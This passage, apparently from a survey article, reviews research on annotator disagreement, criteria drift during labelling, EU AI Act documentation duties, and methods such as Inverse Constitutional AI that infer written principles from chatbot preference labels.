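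Belay and colleagues make a more informative comparison, between grouped and individual annotators, on the 15 datasets where grouping was possible. With a separate head for each group or annotator, grouping scored higher on 11 datasets, but on only three of the six hate speech datasets. On the Gab corpus, grouping scored 73.6 and individual annotators scored 71.9, a difference within the variation between training runs.

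All these scores measure how well the final vote matches the majority label, so they can't show whether the groups preserve minority views. The program sets the number of groups to the smallest number of labels that any item received, usually three, even if the annotators hold five different standards. The method also doesn't identify what any group's standard is.

### Do demographic data help?

A developer might instead group annotators by age, gender or race, expecting people with similar backgrounds to label alike. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people in the United States. The datasets covered offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The team trained Llama 3, a language model, to predict each person's label from the text alone or from the text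 combined with the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifying number for that person, or both.

Demographic data helped the model predict how annotators it had seen in training would label new texts. Each annotator's identifying number helped much more, and adding demographic data to the number brought no substantial further gain. For annotators the model had never seen, demographic data hardly helped.

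To explain the small benefit for familiar annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues compared people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data with people who shared a common combination. The gains were largest for the unique profiles, with no consistent gain for the common ones. The model had evidently used unusual profiles to identify individual annotators and learn their habits, but had learned little about how people of those backgrounds label.

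The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues tested only four demographic attributes, and they cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic data helped but identifying numbers did not. Beliefs might be more useful than demographics, because in the 2021 study attitudes predicted ratings of prejudiced posts more strongly than race or gender did.

Groups can still differ on average even if group membership is a weak predictor of an individual's answer. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another find a post offensive. A survey could easily detect that difference, but knowing someone's group would raise the chance of guessing their answer only from 50% to 55%. Sirotkina's classifier, trained on about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults, predicts which of two audiences, such as Democratic women and Republican men, will view an image more favourably.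 That is a reasonable use of demographic data, but Orlikowski and colleagues' results give little reason to trust such data to predict how one particular woman would label a post.

### Predicting annotators without explaining them

A model can predict that annotator 7 will flag a post without showing why. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that their own method learns people's labelling behaviour "without explicating factors that govern it". Davani and colleagues' design replaces one unexplained standard with 18, because each head applies hundreds of weights to numbers that nobody has named.

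Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, offer a partial answer. They used 35,108 tweets in which 23 annotators had looked for moral themes such as care and harm. Their simpler model gives every annotator the same underlying scores for a tweet, then adds a fixed personal adjustment for each label. If we ignore the third label, "care", a tweet that scores 0.5 for "harm" and 0 for "absent" has a 62% predicted chance of being labeled "harm" by an annotator with no adjustment. For an annotator with an adjustment of −1 for "harm", the chance falls to 38%. The adjustments therefore show which annotators are less likely to choose "harm".

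Such an adjustment describes a threshold but doesn't show which kinds of harm an annotator overlooks. Ren and colleagues also built a more flexible version, in which each annotator has 768 weights. Averaged over five moral themes, the F1 score for predicting individual annotators' labels was 62.6 for a model that ignored who was labelling, 66.8 with the readable adjustments and 72.8 with the flexible weights. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the flexible weights, which are hard to read. Comparing annotators' adjustments also requires care, because some groups of annotators had no tweets in common.

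Researchers could also experiment on the heads. A head can label thousands of invented posts, a task that would tire a human annotator. Researchers could give every head pairs of sentences that differ only in dialect and see which predictions change, much as Slovic used invented companies to study stockbrokers. The result would describe the head's criterion, which they would still have to check with the annotator. Such work is scarce. Xu and Jurgens report that research on disagreement has paid little systematic attention to explanation, and that the explanations some newer models provide are typically not validated against annotators' behaviour.

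### Errors and prejudice

Some disagreement between annotators is not worth preserving. If an annotator clicks "not hateful" all day to finish sooner, the head trained on those labels will predict "not hateful", and the model will represent carelessness as a point of view. Prejudice is a harder problem because it can be sincere and consistent. In the 2021 study, people with high scores for racist beliefs saw less racism in posts such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", and a faithful model of those people would reproduce that judgement.

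Perspectivists can reply that predicting a view does not oblige anyone to act on it. If the labels remain separate, a developer can identify a careless annotator and leave out the model head trained on that person's labels, or decide that some views should not influence moderation. After a majority vote, the same influences remain in the labels, but nobody can remove them. However, Röttger and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell a mistake from a sincere belief when there is no specified right answer.

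Statistical methods that estimate annotators' reliability do not settle the matter because, as Xu and Jurgens explain, they assume that each item has one true label and treat departures from it as error. That assumption suits factual questions, but on a subjective question, someone who understands a reclaimed slur can look unreliable just because most other annotators disagree.

So somebody has to decide whose judgement should count, and for what purpose. The makers of a prescriptive dataset decide this when they write the guidelines, while with a perspectivist model the decision can wait until deployment. Xu and Jurgens note that most studies in the field report differences between groups without saying what outcome would be fair.

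Keeping annotators' labels separate also can't correct a misunderstanding they all share. In the 2021 study, Black and white participants found AAE posts about equally offensive, so recruiting more Black annotators might not have removed the dialect bias. In the 2019 experiment, telling annotators about the dialect changed their answers. If no annotator has that information, every head may learn the same mistake, and the model's outputs will show a consensus on it.

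## Annotation that records the criteria along with the label

A model with a separate head for each annotator preserves their disagreement but not their reasons. Dataset makers could ask annotators for their reasons while they are still looking at the example. People can be wrong about why they chose something, as shoppers were when they explained their choice among identical stockings, so an explanation is evidence of an annotator's criterion rather than proof. It may still rule out some criteria that fit the labels.

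### Reasons as training data

Donahue and Grauman (2011), in *Annotator Rationales for Visual Recognition*, tried this with photographs, adapting a method that Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko had used on film reviews. Crowdworkers sorted pictures into 15 kinds of scene and drew an outline around whatever had most influenced their choice, such as the sink in a kitchen. For each picture, a program then made a second training example that lacked the features inside the outline. Training pushed the classifier to score the two examples at least a set distance apart:

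score of the original − score without the outlined features ≥ μ

A classifier that recognised kitchens by their floor tiles would violate this condition, because removing the sink would leave its score unchanged.

The reasons helped a little. For 13 of the 15 scenes, the classifier did better than the best of three alternatives that used the outlines differently or not at all. On kitchens, its average precision was 0.14, compared with 0.12 for a classifier trained on labels alone. A score of 1 would mean that a classifier ranked every kitchen above every other picture.

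Donahue and Grauman also used photographs from Hot or Not, a website where people rated each other's looks. They labelled the top quarter of ratings attractive and the bottom quarter unattractive, then asked annotators to outline the features that made each person attractive or unattractive. With 100 photographs of men per class, a classifier trained only on the labels was right 54.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding outlines from one annotator on the research team raised this to 60.0%, but adding outlines from crowdworkers left it at 54.9%. Donahue and Grauman suggest that one person's tastes were more consistent and so easier to learn.

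These annotators were explaining labels that came from at least a hundred strangers' ratings, so their outlines could record only a theory of the criterion behind the labels. Even so, one person's theory was good enough to improve the predictions. The classifiers are now obsolete, but HateXplain later used the same idea by having annotators highlight words.

### A yes/no question for each criterion

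An outline around a sink shows which part of the picture mattered, but not what standard the annotator applied to it. Breaking the judgement into written questions and recording an answer to each is more explicit. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil et al., 2026) does this for sentences from commercial documents, which a consulting firm wanted to sort by the reason each sentence gives for buying something. Procurement experts defined three categories of reason, plus one for sentences that give no reason, and wrote three questions for each of the first three categories. One question is whether the sentence mentions financial gain, cost reduction or a measurable return on investment.

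Five language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, answered all nine questions for 4,699 sentences, most of them in French, because the experts would have taken too long. The answers therefore show how clearly models can apply the written criteria, not which criteria people follow when they label.

Rair and colleagues use the votes to distinguish two problems that look the same in ordinary labels. A criterion is unstable if the models often split over whether a sentence meets it. Categories overlap if a sentence meets criteria from more than one category, so annotators who agree on every question may still choose different labels.

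To measure instability, they count only sentences where at least one model answered yes. Otherwise rare criteria would look deceptively clear. All five models agreed that 97% of sentences said nothing about financial gain, which reveals little about how well they would recognise financial gain when it might be there. The last two columns below are shares of the sentences with at least one yes, and a near-tie is a vote of 3 to 2 either way:

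| Category | Criterion | At least one yes | Near-tie | Unanimous yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance and efficiency | Financial gain | 2.8% | 22.9% | 31.3% |
| | Operational benefit | 9.4% | 28.2% | 28.4% |
| | Organisational performance | 12.6% | 28.9% | 26.4% |
| User experience and brand value | User well-being | 9.7% | 35.8% | 15.9% |
| | Reputation | 17.6% | 34.0% | 13.7% |
| | Perceived quality | 24.0% | 23.3% | 44.9% |
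| Obligation and safety | Regulatory compliance | 5.8% | 25.6% | 29.7% |
| | Risk prevention | 14.1% | 27.8% | 35.3% |
| | Mandatory requirement | 10.3% | 38.2% | 20.1% |

"Mandatory requirement" produced the most near-ties. Rair and colleagues attribute this to wording that doesn't specify whether "mandatory" means required by law, by contract or in practice. Perceived quality was clearer, perhaps because sellers signal it with stock words such as "premium".

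Of the 1,951 sentences that met any criterion, 44.6% met criteria from two or more categories. For example, "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive" is about both performance and user experience, and no rewording of either criterion would settle which label it should get. The designers have to add a tie-breaking rule or allow more than one label. For the 44.6% figure, a yes from just one of the five models was enough for a sentence to count as meeting a criterion. When Rair and colleagues required a majority of the models, the figure was still 36.4%.

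Five human experts each assigned one category to every sentence in a separate sample, and their agreement was low (kappa of about 0.28). They split most often between performance and user experience (37.5% of the sentences that met any criterion), the pair where the models also found the most overlap. The other two pairs of categories ranked in the opposite order for the experts and the models. With only three pairs to compare, this is modest support for the overlap measure. The instability measure has less support, because no human answered the nine questions.

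The experts then revised the worst criterion, "reputation", which had covered both checkable awards or certificates and a generally positive image, which is a matter of impression. They made awards and certificates a separate criterion and merged positive image with perceived quality. The new awards criterion had fewer near-ties than "reputation" (28.6% against 34.0%) but applied to under 2% of sentences. The merged criterion had more near-ties than perceived quality alone (32.0% against 23.3%). Rair and colleagues conclude that revising criteria moves the instability elsewhere instead of removing it.

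### Criteria inferred from reviewers' comments

Rair and colleagues needed experts who could state their criteria beforehand. Many experts already explain their judgements by writing comments in the margins of drafts. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn such comments into a rubric, a written list of criteria. Other researchers infer written criteria from preference pairs, but a comment is more informative because it identifies a particular concern about a particular passage.

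The method works like this:

1. A language model reads the training comments and drafts a rubric. Each criterion states when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from neighbouring criteria, with examples.
2. Given the rubric and a passage on which the expert commented, a model predicts the comment and lists the criteria it used.
3. Another model compares the prediction with the real comment and scores it from 0 to 10, depending on whether it raises the same concern at the same level of detail.
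4. A model revises the rubric in light of the mismatches. Because each mismatch comes with the criteria that produced it, the model can split a criterion that is too broad or add one that is missing.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the program keeps the rubric that scored best on a separate set of comments.

The rubric for reviews of research proposals grew from five criteria to nine. The first version covered missing citations and vague research questions. The later one added criteria for unclear wording, for literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, and for when to praise.

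Across nine tasks, the average score on new documents was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 after refinement. Most of the gain therefore came from having a written rubric, even an unrefined one. The average was 3.97 when the model was shown three similar past comments instead of a rubric.

The gains differed greatly between tasks. Only two of the nine tasks used comments written by people, and on those the refined rubric raised the score by about 0.6 points on average. The score for research proposals rose from 3.00 to 3.42, a gain smaller than the typical variation between runs. On the other seven tasks, the average gain was 2.4 points. A language model had written the comments for those tasks from an existing rubric, so they were certain to be based on written criteria, whereas human reviewers may have no such list. The tasks also differ in other ways. The model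 scored 7.98 on essay comments without a rubric, which left little room for improvement, but this doesn't explain the small gain on proposals.

Two features of the test make the scores harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote and graded the predicted comments in the main experiments, and Yoshida and colleagues say the grading still needs checking against human judgement. The model also received the passages the expert had commented on. A reviewer's criterion determines which passages deserve a comment as well as what the comment says, and the test covers only what the comment says.

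### Criteria that form during labelling

All these methods assume that annotators have a criterion to report. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) describes how a person's idea of a category changes as they label, which the paper calls concept evolution. Someone collecting pictures of cats may not have considered whether lions count until one appears.

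In one of their tests, which co-author Saleema Amershi described in the talk *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (2016), nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed about 37 labels each. Careless mistakes and indecision should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. But six of the nine experts made significantly more changes in one direction, which suggests that their standards had shifted.

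Kulesza and colleagues responded with a labelling tool that lets people sort doubtful examples into named groups, such as "lions" or "cat posters", inside the broad categories "cat" and "not cat". Someone who later decides that lions don't count as cats can move the whole group at once. People who used the tool revised their labels more often and ended up more consistent than people who labelled in the usual way. The named groups also partially record the criterion, at the point when the annotator noticed that a decision was needed.

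Ten years later, *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reported something similar among people who check language model outputs. Nine industry practitioners each spent up to 40 minutes using a tool for building automatic checks. Their starting task was to judge how well GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. They chose criteria, most of which the tool had suggested, and marked individual outputs good or bad while thinking aloud.

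Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants began by rejecting any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. They describe it as a catch-22, since people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are.

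They infer that nobody can fully determine the criteria until people have judged some outputs. That is a lot to conclude from nine people who were mostly new to the task, and an annotator who has applied the same policy for a year may well have firmer standards. But concept evolution affected experts on a simpler task, and Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) report in *Revolt* that complete guidelines often take too much work to write, even for concepts that seem simple.

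When criteria drift, it is also unclear which standard is better. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. Consistent labels can hide drift. One participant twice marked an output bad to match earlier grades, without believing that it was bad. Those labels would look reliable in a consistency test, but they record a standard that the participant had already given up.

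### Early and late labels in one dataset

Developers normally pool all of an annotator's labels. Suppose one of the people who relaxed the proper-noun rule had done so halfway through grading 1,000 outputs. An output with two proper nouns out of three would be "bad" in the first 500 and "good" in the rest. If such outputs were equally common in both halves, a model trained on all the labels would learn to give them a 50% chance of being good, which was never the annotator's view. A held-out test set drawn from both halves would contain the same contradiction, which would look like random noise.

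The result is worse if the examples change along with the standard. If the second 500 outputs came from a newer chatbot, the model could learn that the newer chatbot's style makes an answer good, when the labels improved only because the annotator had become more lenient. Shuffling the examples before labelling prevents this, though it doesn't remove the contradictions.

Repeating items without telling annotators can show how much their standards have moved. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, had two annotators label sentences for, among other things, whether they were annoying. Each unknowingly labelled 80 sentences twice, and they gave the same label both times for 61 and 67 of them. The first annotator's changes into and out of "annoying" nearly balanced, so drift isn't inevitable. The second annotator's rate of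 "annoying" labels for papers from 2026 jumped from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day, but stayed level within each batch, so drift may be sudden when it happens. Because the sentences came in random order, the drift affected comparisons between groups of sentences less than it affected the overall rate.

If no texts were labeled twice, a developer can train one model on early labels and another on late ones, then test both on early labels that neither model was trained on. *Validating Label Consistency in NER Data Annotation* (2021) proposes this kind of test for any two parts of a dataset. If annotators applied the same standard to both parts, the two models should do about equally well. The models' scores could also differ because the texts differ, so the test works best when the texts were shuffled before labeling.

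Repairing labels is easier when someone has recorded what changed. If a bank lowers the threshold for a suspicious payment from 5,000 to 3,000, only the labels of payments between those amounts can be out of date. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) automates this reasoning for rules a computer can execute. Its system reprocessed 14.7% of past records on average and found 94.6% of those affected by the change. Concept evolution and criteria drift usually leave no such record. A developer who suspects either can keep the date of every label and each version of the guidelines, and ask annotators to recheck their early borderline cases.

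### The EU AI Act's rules on documenting labels

The European Union's AI Act will require documentation of this kind for "high-risk" systems. These include many that screen job applicants, grade students or assess creditworthiness, but not normally comment filters.

Article 10 requires developers to follow suitable practices for managing their training, validation and test data, and these practices must cover operations such as annotation and labelling. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe, where relevant, the origin of the data, how the developer obtained and selected them, and the labelling procedures.

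The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

A developer could probably satisfy the rule on labelling procedures by filing the annotators' instructions with an account of who did the labelling and how their answers were combined. That would document the written criterion, but neither Article 10 nor Annex IV requires the annotators' reasons, their individual labels or the order in which they gave them. The duty to state assumptions could reveal more. For the North Carolina bail data, an honest statement would have to say that "detained" included people who couldn't pay, which a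 reader would not infer from the law's standard of risk.

Article 10 also says that data should be, as far as possible, free of errors. A developer might take that as a reason to delete minority labels on subjective questions, which would also remove much of the evidence of the annotators' criteria. The Act gives market surveillance authorities access to the training data of high-risk systems where their work requires it. An authority could try to work out the annotators' criteria, much as Hoffman did with clinicians, if the developer has kept each annotator's labels. With only the majority labels, it could at best recover a criterion that describes the combined vote.

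## Chatbot preferences summarised as written principles

Preference datasets rarely record why one chatbot answer was chosen over another. They may hold tens of thousands of these choices, too many for anyone to read through and spot the pattern. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model write down the pattern as a short list of principles.

Inverse Constitutional AI is named after Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model uses it to revise its own answers and to judge which of two answers is better. These judgements can replace human labels in training. Inverse Constitutional AI starts from the labels and looks for a constitution that would produce them.

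Findeis and colleagues treat this as a problem of compression. If M is a language model and c is a list of at most n principles, the aim is to find

the c that maximises agreement(original labels, labels M gives when it follows c)

Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which M picks the same answer as the annotator. Agreement on pairs not used to write the list is called reconstruction accuracy. The list's length must be limited because a list with one principle per pair could record every choice.

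### From pairs to principles

The algorithm has five steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model sees one pair and its label, and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. **Cluster.** Another model turns each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard program groups similar principles.
3. **Remove duplicates.** The program keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
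4. **Test.** For each principle and each pair, a language model decides which answer the principle favours, or that it isn't relevant. The program compares these verdicts with the labels.
5. **Filter.** The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct verdicts minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, usually five.

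The first step produces only guesses at the principles. These guesses become evidence when they predict other choices, so testing and filtering them matters most. When Findeis and colleagues picked principles at random instead of testing and filtering them, accuracy in one experiment fell from 66% to 41%, which is below chance.

Some guessed principles apply only to the pair of responses that prompted them. When Henneking and Beger (2025) ran the algorithm in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, one principle it produced was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", which is a hot sauce. If the program picks a principle at random from a group, it can choose one like this over a better one. They asked the model for more general principles, kept the most central one in each group and compared several similar pairs at once. Together, these changes raised accuracy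 from 60.65% to 60.75% on 500 pairs from Anthropic's data on harmless answers.

### Tests on known rules and real preferences

Findeis and colleagues first built small datasets from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry, then used labels from people. The table compares a language model's judgements before and after it was given a constitution. The judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo for the invented rules and GPT-4o for the rest.

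| Labels | Without constitution | With constitution | Tested on new pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: cats, green, lemon | 37.8% | 86.7% | No |
| Invented: truthful, helpful, polite | 100% | 92.2% | No |
| The same, with labels reversed | 0% | 84.4% | No |
| AlpacaEval | 72.6% | 68.5% | Yes |
| AlpacaEval, with labels reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% | Yes |
| Chatbot Arena, user A | 83.3% | 93.1% | No |
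| Chatbot Arena, user B | 88.9% | 94.4% | No |
| PRISM, group A | 58.3% | 77.2% | No |
| PRISM, group B | 57.1% | 61.5% | No |

AlpacaEval is a set of 648 pairs of chatbot responses, each judged by four people. The algorithm wrote its principles from 65 pairs, and GPT-4o then labelled another 65. On the ordinary labels, GPT-4o was slightly less accurate with the principles than without them. Findeis and colleagues suggest that it concentrated on the few principles and ignored finer distinctions it would otherwise have made.

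GPT-4o's choices already matched most of the annotators' preferences, so the researchers reversed every label to test whether a constitution could change how the model judged. With the constitution, its accuracy on the reversed labels rose from 27% to 66%, while a small reward model fine-tuned on the same few pairs reached only 38%. But simply reversing GPT-4o's verdicts, without a constitution, would have given 72%. The principles may have worked largely by making the judge prefer bad answers. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles can bring out an "opposite persona", which then affects pairs that none of the principles covers.

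The Chatbot Arena results come from two members of the public, one of whom had compared 12 pairs of answers and the other 9. Averaged over repeated runs, their personal constitutions improved agreement with their choices by about one pair for the first person and half a pair for the second, measured on the same pairs the algorithm used to write the constitutions. This evidence is too weak to show that the method can capture one person's taste.

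In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, people born in one region (group A) ranked the model Mistral-7B unusually high, and people born in another (group B) ranked Llama-2-7B unusually low. The constitutions generated to explain this known difference suggest that group A liked concise answers and group B wanted more detailed descriptions. However, the 30 pairs for group A were all ones that Mistral-7B had won. Any trait that sets Mistral's answers apart would reproduce those labels, whether or not group A cared about it.

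The method is more convincing as a way to find unwanted patterns. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. Choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the labels in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM, and the principle applied to 97% of pairs in both. Choosing the answer that put neutrality ahead of information matched 58% of the relevant labels in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena. The annotators probably never meant to reward padding, but a reward model trained on their labels could still learn to reward it, which makes the pattern worth knowing about whatever its cause.

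### Combining the principles

In June 2026 two of the method's inventors joined in a critique of it. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, argue that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule, because it leaves open what to do when the principles conflict. They divide the work into three roles:

- The **discoverer** is the model that proposes principles.
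- The **annotator** is the model that applies each principle separately to each pair and votes for answer A, answer B or "not applicable". (It is called the voting model below, to avoid confusion with the people who labelled the pairs.)
- The **executor** turns the principles into a final choice. It can be a language model that reads the whole list, or a fixed rule for counting the votes.

Suppose that a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. Answer A is two accurate sentences. Answer B is a long numbered list that recommends bleach, which damages wool. A constitution has three principles, with invented figures for how often each one matched the labels in training:

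| Select the response that... | Accuracy in training | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| is factually accurate | 70% | A |
| uses numbered steps | 62% | B |
| gives more detail | 58% | B |

Two of the three principles favour B, so B wins by majority vote. A wins under a priority rule, which follows the most accurate principle that applies and ignores the rest. A compromise is to weight each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the principle's accuracy. This is the best weighting if the principles err independently. A then gets 0.85 and B gets 0.49 + 0.32 = 0.81, so A wins. B would win if the third principle's accuracy were 60% instead of 58%. Nothing in the constitution favours one of these rules over the others, so a language model that read it could choose either answer.

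Clifford and colleagues measured how often different methods of applying the same principles give different labels. They used AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, with six language models and constitutions of 30 principles. Majority vote and the priority rule chose the same answer on 83% of test pairs, but majority vote and a language model judge agreed on only 73%. Two methods with the accuracies of that second pair would agree on about 53% if their errors were unrelated, so the two often made the same errors.

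The votes also depend on the model. When two different models both considered a principle applicable, they voted for the same answer 72% of the time, or 73% with the improved principles described below. A single model that repeated the task voted the same way 81% of the time. Models may differ less as they improve. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, disagreed most with the others, while DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another on 78% to 80% of votes. The instructions told models to choose an answer even when uncertain, so some votes were probably close to random.

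### Refined principles

Clifford and colleagues also tried to write better principles with a refined method, ICAI+. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 labelled pairs and discards it early if it rarely applies or is barely better than guessing. If a principle is mediocre, ICAI+ gives the discoverer examples of where that principle succeeded and failed, and the discoverer rewrites it. The original method had produced principles such as "Select the response that includes more specific hashtags". The refined principles often contain exceptions, for example that an answer should give concrete specifics unless the user asked for brevity.

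Average accuracy on test pairs changed as follows:

| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Many decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Priority rule | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Agreement between the language model judge and majority vote rose from 73% to 78%, and majority vote became nearly as accurate as the judge (66% versus 67% in the paper's abstract, though the detailed results are slightly lower). The smaller gap is useful because anyone can check a count of votes, whereas how a language model weighs 30 principles is hidden. With the original principles, the judge had probably used its own preferences where criteria were vague or missing.

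A single decision tree did worst because, although a tree can in principle represent any way of combining votes, a majority vote can require a very large one. A branch can establish a majority for A only after finding more than half the votes for A, which can happen in many ways. With 31 principles that always apply, an exact majority vote needs a tree with at least 2¹⁵ = 32,768 endpoints. The priority rule needs no more than 63, even if some principles don't apply. Small trees therefore tend to rely on a few principles, like the priority rule, and lose the information in the others.

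### What an accuracy of 65% means

Guessing would match half the labels, and no criterion could match them all, because people contradict themselves. Suppose they do so 25% of the time, the rate that Xu and Jurgens cite for other language tasks, and that each choice follows the annotator's criterion with probability q, independently of the others. Two choices on the same pair then match with probability

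q² + (1 − q)² = 0.75, which gives q ≈ 0.85

Someone who knew the criterion perfectly would therefore predict about 85% of labels correctly. An accuracy of 65% is (65 − 50) / (85 − 50) ≈ 43% of the way from guessing to that ceiling. If the annotators had different criteria, the ceiling for any single list would be lower, so 65% would be closer to it.

That calculation overstates how much the principles help, because it attributes everything the judge got right to them. Henneking and Beger gave their judge an irrelevant constitution, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs, and it still matched 56.6% of the labels for harmlessness. With the constitution extracted from the data, it matched 60.65%, so more than half of the improvement over guessing was possible without relevant principles.

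*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison, in which three language model judges applied rubrics from six sources to four preference datasets. Rubrics from Inverse Constitutional AI gave an average accuracy of 67.5%. Rubrics from AgentEval, which writes its criteria from a description of the task without using any preference labels, averaged 68.2%. A list of criteria can therefore reach an accuracy in the high 60s without containing anything learned from the annotators.

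The researchers' own method initially did worst, at 65.0%, because it favoured criteria on which the two answers often differed. Answers often differ in length, for example, but the longer one may be preferred only half the time. Keeping only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher raised the average to 68.6%. With the smallest of the three judges, however, this improved rubric did worse than no rubric.

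Models can also reach similar accuracy with different principles. Clifford and colleagues had DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each write a constitution for PRISM and then act as judge. DeepSeek matched 65.7% of test labels and GPT-4o-mini matched 66.0%. DeepSeek's first ten principles included showing understanding of the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice on cash flow. When the researchers counted votes instead of using the models as judges, accuracy was 65.2% for DeepSeek and 60.8% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's own judgement had apparently made up for a weaker list of principles.

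An accuracy in the mid-60s thus shows that a constitution and a judge together reproduce part of the annotators' behaviour. To find out how much the constitution contributes, researchers need to compare it with the same judge working without one and with a simple count of votes. Even the count is not free of the model's taste, since a language model casts the votes, and it may favour whichever answer it likes better overall. (Methods that start from measurable features of the answers depend less on a model's guesses about people's reasons.)

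### Rubrics with weights

Some newer methods learn how to combine criteria as well as what they are. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, used a language model to collect criteria that distinguish the better answer from the worse one in about 36,600 preference pairs. For a prompt x and two answers, their system calculates

score = sum over criteria of αᵢ(x) × wᵢ × zᵢ

Here zᵢ records which answer a judge prefers on criterion i and how clearly, wᵢ is the criterion's general importance, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to this prompt. A positive score favours the first answer. Training adjusts the weights so that the score favours the preferred answer by a clear margin. The system then looks for new criteria in the pairs it still gets wrong or barely gets right. For each new prompt, it uses the six criteria with the highest combined weights.

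The system was right on 82.8% of pairs in RubricBench, a collection in which superficial features often mislead judges. The same judge scored 83.1% with rubrics people wrote for each prompt and 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself. These figures are not comparable with those for AlpacaEval or PRISM, because RubricBench's makers chose the pairs differently and its labels may be more consistent.

When Sun and colleagues gave the six chosen criteria equal weight, accuracy fell to 64.3%. Dawes, by contrast, had found that equal weights did better than weights fitted to judges for grades and diagnoses. The results may differ because his features mostly agreed with each other, whereas many RubricBench answers do well on one criterion and badly on another. A plain list of criteria omits the weights, which are a large part of the overall standard in such cases.

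The system's criteria differed from the human rubrics, although the two were almost equally accurate. They led to different choices on 27% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those. In one case, the user asked for help polishing a personal statement. The system's criteria favoured an answer that offered neat bullet points of advice, while the human rubric required a revised statement.

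*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies the same idea to images. A model writes candidate rubrics to explain people's choices between generated images, and discards any that don't reproduce the choice they were written to explain. A second step merges the remaining rubrics into one. With this rubric, GPT-5's agreement with human labels on a large image dataset rose from 72.4% to 76.1%.

### Adding people's reasons

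If annotators recorded their reasons, a model doesn't have to infer them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset with written justifications. A user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the chatbot said it didn't speak that language and asked the user to rephrase in English. In the other, which was longer, it asked what the two words meant. The annotator preferred the longer answer. A model given only that label might infer that annotators like detail, but the annotator explained that the shorter answer sounded snarky and dismissive.

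Bell and colleagues' method turns such explanations into principles, then groups and summarises these and keeps the ones that best predict the labels. The principles it keeps make up half of the constitution. The other half comes from a survey in which people described how AI should behave in general, because issues such as safety or discrimination rarely come up in ordinary conversations.

When 51 people compared the new constitution with one from Inverse Constitutional AI, 41 personally preferred the new one. They often praised its attention to safety, ethics and fairness, which were much more common themes in the survey than in the annotators' explanations, so the annotators' reasons may not explain the preference. The result also doesn't show that the constitution accurately describes why annotators chose as they did. Another 50 people, who rated the principles one at a time without seeing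 the full lists, showed no clear preference for either set.

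## Chatbot preferences broken into measurable features

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first list the ways paired answers tend to differ, without looking at the labels, and then test which differences predict people's choices. Inverse Constitutional AI instead starts from a language model's guesses about why someone preferred an answer.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

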